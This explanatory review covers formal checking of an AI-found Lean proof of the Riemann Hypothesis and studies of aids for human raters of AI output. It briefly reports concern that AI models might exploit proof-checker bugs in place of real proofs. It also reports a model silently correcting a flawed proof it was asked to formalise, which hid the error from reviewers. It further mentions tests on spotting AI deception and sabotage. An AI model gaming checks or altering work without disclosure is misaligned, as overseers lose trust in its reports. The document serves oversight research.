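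Sutherland (2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*) and Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on a powerful computer to check the whole exported proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one type of definition it used. Another checker reached its step limit on five of the files, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. People who use such tools need to know whether a checker found an error or couldn't finish.

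Several proof checkers are necessary because any one of them can have bugs. Checkers written separately are less likely to share a bug, much as two raters catch more errors if they miss different ones. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked. Breitner also created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

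Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose AI had found the proof. The verdicts came from ordinary checking programs. The company connection would have been a serious weakness if the two mathematicians had relied on the agent's opinion of the mathematics instead. Both also published what others would need to repeat the checks.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein finished checking this edition the next day, and in one five-hour run, six checkers accepted it. The theorem statements were identical to the originals, so nobody had to audit them again. Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be more readable, so the shortest proof is not necessarily the easiest for a person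 to follow.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Many AI-written proofs come as a paper and a Lean version, and the paper may contain an error even if the Lean version passes its check. Bastounis and colleagues gave an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, the flawed proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. The Lean check therefore showed that the theorem was true but did not reveal the error in the written proof.

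The same can happen in research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean version and found several differences. As stated in the paper, one estimate needs only four additional derivatives of a function (measures of how it changes), but the closest Lean result needs five. The Lean result is weaker, so it doesn't confirm the paper's estimate. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code does not show that the paper's argument is right, but they do not claim that the argument is wrong.

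How useful a formal check is to a rater depends on what the rater has to judge. Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can concentrate on the statement and the assumptions. Someone who is grading the written proof, for a benchmark or to train a model, still has to read it, or at least compare it with the formal version step by step. A Lean check can help this rater by ruling out a false theorem, but a rater who sees that the check passed might rely on it too much and read the written proof less critically.

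### Helping people understand a checked proof

A formal check doesn't show why a theorem is true or which of its ideas might be useful elsewhere. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. The most digested proof has a paper that people can read. The second has a clear general strategy, but its paper still needs work. The Riemann hypothesis proof, which existed only in Lean, ranks last.

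People soon began to build reading aids for the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* is an interactive map of all 175,187 files, and it notes that just two of them contain the whole claim. Another map, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links the steps to the Lean code. It also marks which parts of the argument computers have checked separately and which they have checked only as part of the whole proof, so readers can see how far to rely on the map's account of each component.

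Rubinstein instead used three AI systems to help write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The second draft, from November 22, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further statements that it does not prove outright. Like any summary, the guide may contain errors that the original doesn't. These would not affect the Lean proof, but they could mislead readers, who have no practical way to compare the guide with all 17 million lines of the proof.

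## How can one tell whether an aid works and is worth its time?

Nobody has measured whether the maps and guides to the Riemann hypothesis proof help people judge it correctly. A useful test compares people who have an aid with similar people who don't, on outputs whose errors the researchers already know. The aid also has to do better than other uses of the same time, such as having a second person rate the output.

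### What a sound test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a table of central claims helps raters find errors in 40-page AI reports. It should decide at random who gets the table, because the most diligent raters might otherwise volunteer for it. Both groups should receive the same instructions about which errors matter, since instructions alone greatly improved detection in the experiment on security flaws.

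The reports used to test an aid should be as long as the ones raters normally see, since an aid that reduces how much raters must remember may seem useless on a two-page report. The company should also measure sensitivity and specificity separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when raters miss most of the errors.

The recorded time should include the time spent filling in the table. The test should also run over several sessions, since an aid's benefit can fade with practice, as it did for DeepMind's raters.

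Small mistakes can make even a large study hard to interpret. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people, some of whom had AI help, on tasks such as recognising deception by an AI. Their records don't establish that they assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups may have causes other than the AI help.

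They also describe two errors that they caught in time. On one set of factual questions, leftover data gave the unaided group about seven answers per question and the aided groups about three. The researchers took the most common answer as the group's answer, a method that is more accurate with more answers, so the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of the aids. On another set, software discarded 26% of the unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded fewer than 0.1% in one aided group, whose form prevented the problem. This difference accounted for most of that aid's apparent advantage.

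### A trial with real court files

One trial meets most of these requirements. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, a court can issue a default judgment in favour of the creditor. In Los Angeles, court attorneys first check more than a dozen legal requirements, which takes about four minutes per case on average. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that recommends a verdict on each requirement and quotes the evidence from the case file.

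The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases, whose files averaged about 55 pages. Three trained research assistants had independently checked every case, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as the correct answer.

With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. The table shows sensitivity and specificity by type of defect.

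| Consequence of the defect | Reviews of defective cases per group | Sensitivity, without and with the assistant | Specificity, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court should refuse the judgment | 11 | 73%, 82% | 82%, 91% |
| Court should reduce the amount | 18 | 61%, 94% | 93%, 91% |
| Creditor should amend the documents | 44 | 86%, 89% | 69%, 82% |

The trial is good evidence that the assistant saved time and improved overall accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it helped with the most serious defects. The rise from 73% to 82% in the first row is a difference of one review.

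When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which may have lowered the sensitivity of the slower, unaided group. But that group had a checklist and more time than court staff normally get, so the baseline was fairly strong. Each student attended only one session, so the trial didn't test whether the benefit lasts.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

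Serious natural errors are rare, so a test needs many outputs to include enough of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 60% to 75% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 150 opportunities to find an error in each group. At the rate in the court trial, it would take about 2,800 case reviews per group to reach 150 defects of the most serious kind. With five seeded errors in every report, 30 reviews per group would provide as many opportunities, though researchers would need somewhat more because one reviewer's results on different errors are not independent.

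A disadvantage of testing an aid with seeded errors is that they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. If an AI misreads a source, it may build the next three paragraphs on the misreading, so everything seems to fit. An error that someone inserts afterwards may contradict the surrounding text, which makes it easier to notice. Raters who have already found several errors may also search harder for more.

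A sensitivity of 60% for seeded errors therefore doesn't mean that raters find 60% of natural ones. The difference between two groups is more reliable, because both face the same errors, but it can still be misleading if the aid works better on seeded errors than on natural ones. For example, an AI critic might be unusually good at finding errors that a similar AI planted. Researchers can reduce this problem by seeding the kinds of error found in earlier outputs.

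They should also have experts examine any other errors that raters report, so that finding a natural error doesn't count as a false alarm. Chauvin and colleagues did something similar in their study of novice peer reviewers. Their experts reconsidered all 372 apparent false alarms, without knowing who had raised them, and changed only eight verdicts. Such a check can't reveal an error that the reviewers and the experts all missed.

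If the aid makes judgments, researchers can plant errors in those too. *EduPanel* (2026) describes such a test with an AI that rates teaching videos. Experts recognised 44% of the errors planted in its ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% without one. A test should therefore record the reviewer's final verdict as well as whether the reviewer noticed a problem.

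Averages can also hide a few very trusting raters. Riley and colleagues had translators review existing error marks and secretly added false marks to one document in each language pair. The median translator left 9% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 14% for English to German, but one translator left 79%.

### Why agreement and confidence can mislead

An AI aid can make raters agree more simply because they all copy it. The results of Shi and colleagues fit this pattern. One of their aids showed raters three possible answers with reasons, and the other divided the question into parts and filled in most of the answers. The table gives the accuracy of groups of three raters.

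| Aid | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, without and with the aid | Overall accuracy, without and with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 37%, 21% | 62.5%, 61.7% |
| Question divided into parts | 36%, 22% | 62.5%, 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the aided groups corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. If the aids caused this difference, a developer who wants people to catch what the AI misses would be worse off with either aid.

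Riley and colleagues used agreement more carefully. They checked whether reviewing the marks brought raters into closer agreement with others who had worked separately on the same translation. This check rules out simple copying, but everyone could still overlook the same error.

Confidence is no better as a measure of whether an aid works. Raters who were given the divided questions became more confident, although they corrected fewer AI errors. In the court trial, accuracy improved but confidence did not rise significantly. Satisfaction can show whether people are likely to keep using an aid, but it may not show whether the aid helps them. The programmers who compared divided versions of a program could not tell which would help them more.

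### What published evaluations leave out

Most published evaluations don't contain enough information to judge their reliability. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, June 2026) analysed how researchers report human evaluation of long-form text. The team started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used keyword searches and AI models to narrow these to 1,891 that seemed to study long-form generation and use human evaluation. They then coded 284 papers by hand, all from 2024 and 2025.

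| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of outputs rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Guidelines for raters | About 50% |
| Reasons for choosing those qualities | About 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Any procedure to ensure the quality of the ratings | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| A calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

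Papers that gave these numbers used a median of three raters and 170 outputs. Without a calculation like the one above, readers can't tell whether a finding of "no difference" means that two systems are equally good or that the sample was too small to show one.

A paper got credit in the coding for mentioning its guidelines even if the guidelines were poor, so their quality may be worse than it appears in the table. But missing information doesn't prove that the work was careless, because some researchers may have written good guidelines and not published them.

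Human evaluation is also becoming less common in research on long-form generation. Figures from Mei and colleagues imply that about 61% of papers used it in 2023 and 43% in 2025. At the same time, researchers increasingly use human ratings to check AI judges, so an unreliable rating can affect every later evaluation by the judge it was used to check.

### Correcting for harsh and lenient raters

Some unreliability comes from raters who are consistently harsher than others. Suppose Ana gives report X a 5 and Ben gives report Y a 4. If Ana also gives report Z a 6 and Ben gives it a 5, Ben is probably one point harsher, so X and Y may be equally good.

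Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this idea with a statistical model from educational testing. It estimates how likely an output is to receive a score of k instead of k − 1:

log(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here, θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. The last term, τₖ, describes how the rater uses that part of the scale, so it can show whether a rater avoids very high and very low scores.

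They tested the model on ratings of news summaries from OpenAI's early work on human feedback, in which 15 raters scored summaries from 19 sources on a seven-point scale. Among the AI systems, T5 had the highest average score. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of these two models had received many of its ratings from an unusually harsh rater.

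The new ranking is tentative. The researchers had to fit the model separately for each source, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable, and they call the work a proof of concept. The method also needs enough overlap between raters. If Ana and Ben never rate the same report, and no chain of shared reports links them through other raters, the model can't separate Ben's severity from the quality of the reports he rated.

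The model also cannot recover errors that nobody noticed. If every rater misses the same false claim and gives a report full marks for accuracy, the ratings contain no evidence of the error. The ratings can show that Ben is harsher than Ana, but not that both are too lenient, because adding the same number to θ and ρ leaves θ − ρ unchanged. Researchers need some outputs with known errors to detect that shared leniency.

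### When extra flags are worth resolving

An aid that finds more errors usually raises more false alarms, which someone has to resolve. On the eight reporting topics, COBPeer, the compulsory checklist for novice peer reviewers, had a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 20% for usual review, but its specificity was 61%, compared with 77%.

Suppose 20 of 100 items are flawed. Usual review flags 4 flawed items and about 18 sound ones, 22 in total. The tool flags about 17 flawed items and 31 sound ones, 48 in total. It catches 13 more errors but raises 26 more flags, so people must resolve about two extra flags for each extra error caught.

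The tool itself also takes time. Chauvin and colleagues asked the novices to spend no more than 30 minutes on a manuscript but did not record how long they took. At 30 minutes for eight topics, 100 items would take 375 minutes. If each flag takes another 5 minutes to resolve, and usual reviewers spend almost no separate time on these topics, the tool saves time overall when

minutes lost per missed error > (375 + 5 × extra flags) ÷ extra errors caught

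| Flawed items out of 100 | Extra errors caught | Extra flags | Extra flags per extra error | Tool pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 16.5 | 25 | 11.6 hours |
| 5 | 3.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 hours |
| 20 | 13.2 | 26 | 2.0 | 38 minutes |
| 50 | 33 | 41 | 1.2 | 18 minutes |

A tool that is well worth using on careless drafts can waste time on nearly perfect ones. As AI outputs improve, an aid with many false alarms becomes harder to justify, unless the remaining errors are serious. A missing detail in a background section may waste ten minutes of a reader's time, while a bug that deletes customer records could take weeks to fix.

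These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when errors are rarer than in the study, where about 40% of the reporting items were flawed. This assumption may be wrong, because reviewers who rarely find errors may become less attentive.

A project can also improve the balance between errors caught and false alarms by removing questions that raise too many false alarms. Based on the published rates, for the question about how a trial generated its random sequence, the tool would catch 8 more of 20 errors and raise 7 fewer false alarms among the 80 sound items. For the question about how many patients entered and left the trial, it would catch 15 more errors but raise 46 more false alarms.

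### Spending the same time on another rater

If an aid adds an hour to each review, the fair comparison is with another use of that hour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab proposes measuring the marginal value of human time in human-AI teams, meaning how much performance changes with each additional minute.

A second rater is the most obvious alternative. If two people each find a share s of the errors, and what one misses has no connection with what the other misses, together they find

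1 − (1 − s)²

Two raters who each find 30% of the errors would together find 51% if they miss errors independently. They would find fewer if they tend to miss the same ones, and combining their findings would also combine their false alarms.

Some of the best data come from researchers who screen the abstracts of scientific papers to find relevant studies. In a randomised trial described in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single reviewers found 86.6% of the relevant studies and pairs found 97.5%. Pairs would have found 98.2% if each reviewer's mistakes were independent of the other's, so their mistakes overlapped only a little. A pair needs about two and a half times as much time as a single reviewer.

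Single reviewers vary a lot in how many studies they miss. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review that found a median of 5% and a range from 0% to 58%. The missed studies don't always change the conclusions. One analysis found that single screening substantially changed them in three of six cases, and another found no change.

Using one better-qualified rater may take less time than using two raters. *Paper 2*, a guide to rapid literature reviews, cites a study in which experienced reviewers working alone missed 3% of eligible studies and less experienced ones missed 6%. Expertise may matter more for harder judgments. Adding a statistician to peer review had a larger estimated effect than adding a checklist, though both estimates were uncertain.

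Screening a short summary is much easier than judging a long AI output. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports results for harder material, including questions about long texts and transcripts of AI agents. Individual raters were right 43.5% of the time, and majority votes were right 49.9% of the time. Voting raised accuracy from 52% to 61% on the questions about long texts, but it made almost no difference to recognising sabotage in agent transcripts (44% for individuals, 42% with voting). More raters of the same kind would probably not have helped with that task.

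In the same study, showing raters an AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38% on questions where the AI was unsure. The gain came mainly from raters adopting correct suggestions, and the AI alone also got 38%, so a developer could have reached the same accuracy without raters. The gain looks better than the one from adding raters, but the two were measured on different questions.

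The third option is for the same person to look longer. Riley and colleagues compared this with using a second rater. Professional translators who reviewed their own marks added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the existing marks, depending on the languages. Those who reviewed someone else's marks added 55% to 59% and deleted about twice as large a share of the existing ones. Some of these changes may have been wrong, but a second rater seems to find more than the first rater does on a second look.

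Reviewing an AI's marks took translators 2% to 12% less time than marking from scratch and brought their marks closer to the reviewed human marks. It may therefore be the best choice when a project can pay for only one pass. More time does not guarantee better verdicts, since large increases in the time people took did not consistently come with higher accuracy in the study by Shi and colleagues.

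To test an aid directly on long reports, researchers could give every group the same budget per report, such as the cost of two hours of a rater's time. One group would have a single rater with the aid, another a single rater without it, and a third two raters working an hour each. A fourth could have a more expensive specialist for as long as the budget allows. None of these studies made that comparison.

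### Shared benchmarks for human oversight

Researchers could compare aids more easily if they tested them on the same outputs. Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 items for this purpose in May 2026 and offered to share them on request. In October, Shi and colleagues followed with 3,957 items from eight datasets and a leaderboard that compares people, AI models and combinations of the two.

In the leaderboard's tests, people and AI often made different mistakes. Groups of unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have reached 78.0%. None of the tested methods for choosing between people and AI came close. Even the best version for each combination of settings was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

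Both collections consist mainly of questions, conversations and agent transcripts with a single correct answer, so neither can show whether an aid helps with a 60-page report or a large code change. The October group has published the code for its rating platform but not the individual human ratings, to protect the raters' anonymity. Other researchers can build on the platform but must collect new ratings to check the results.
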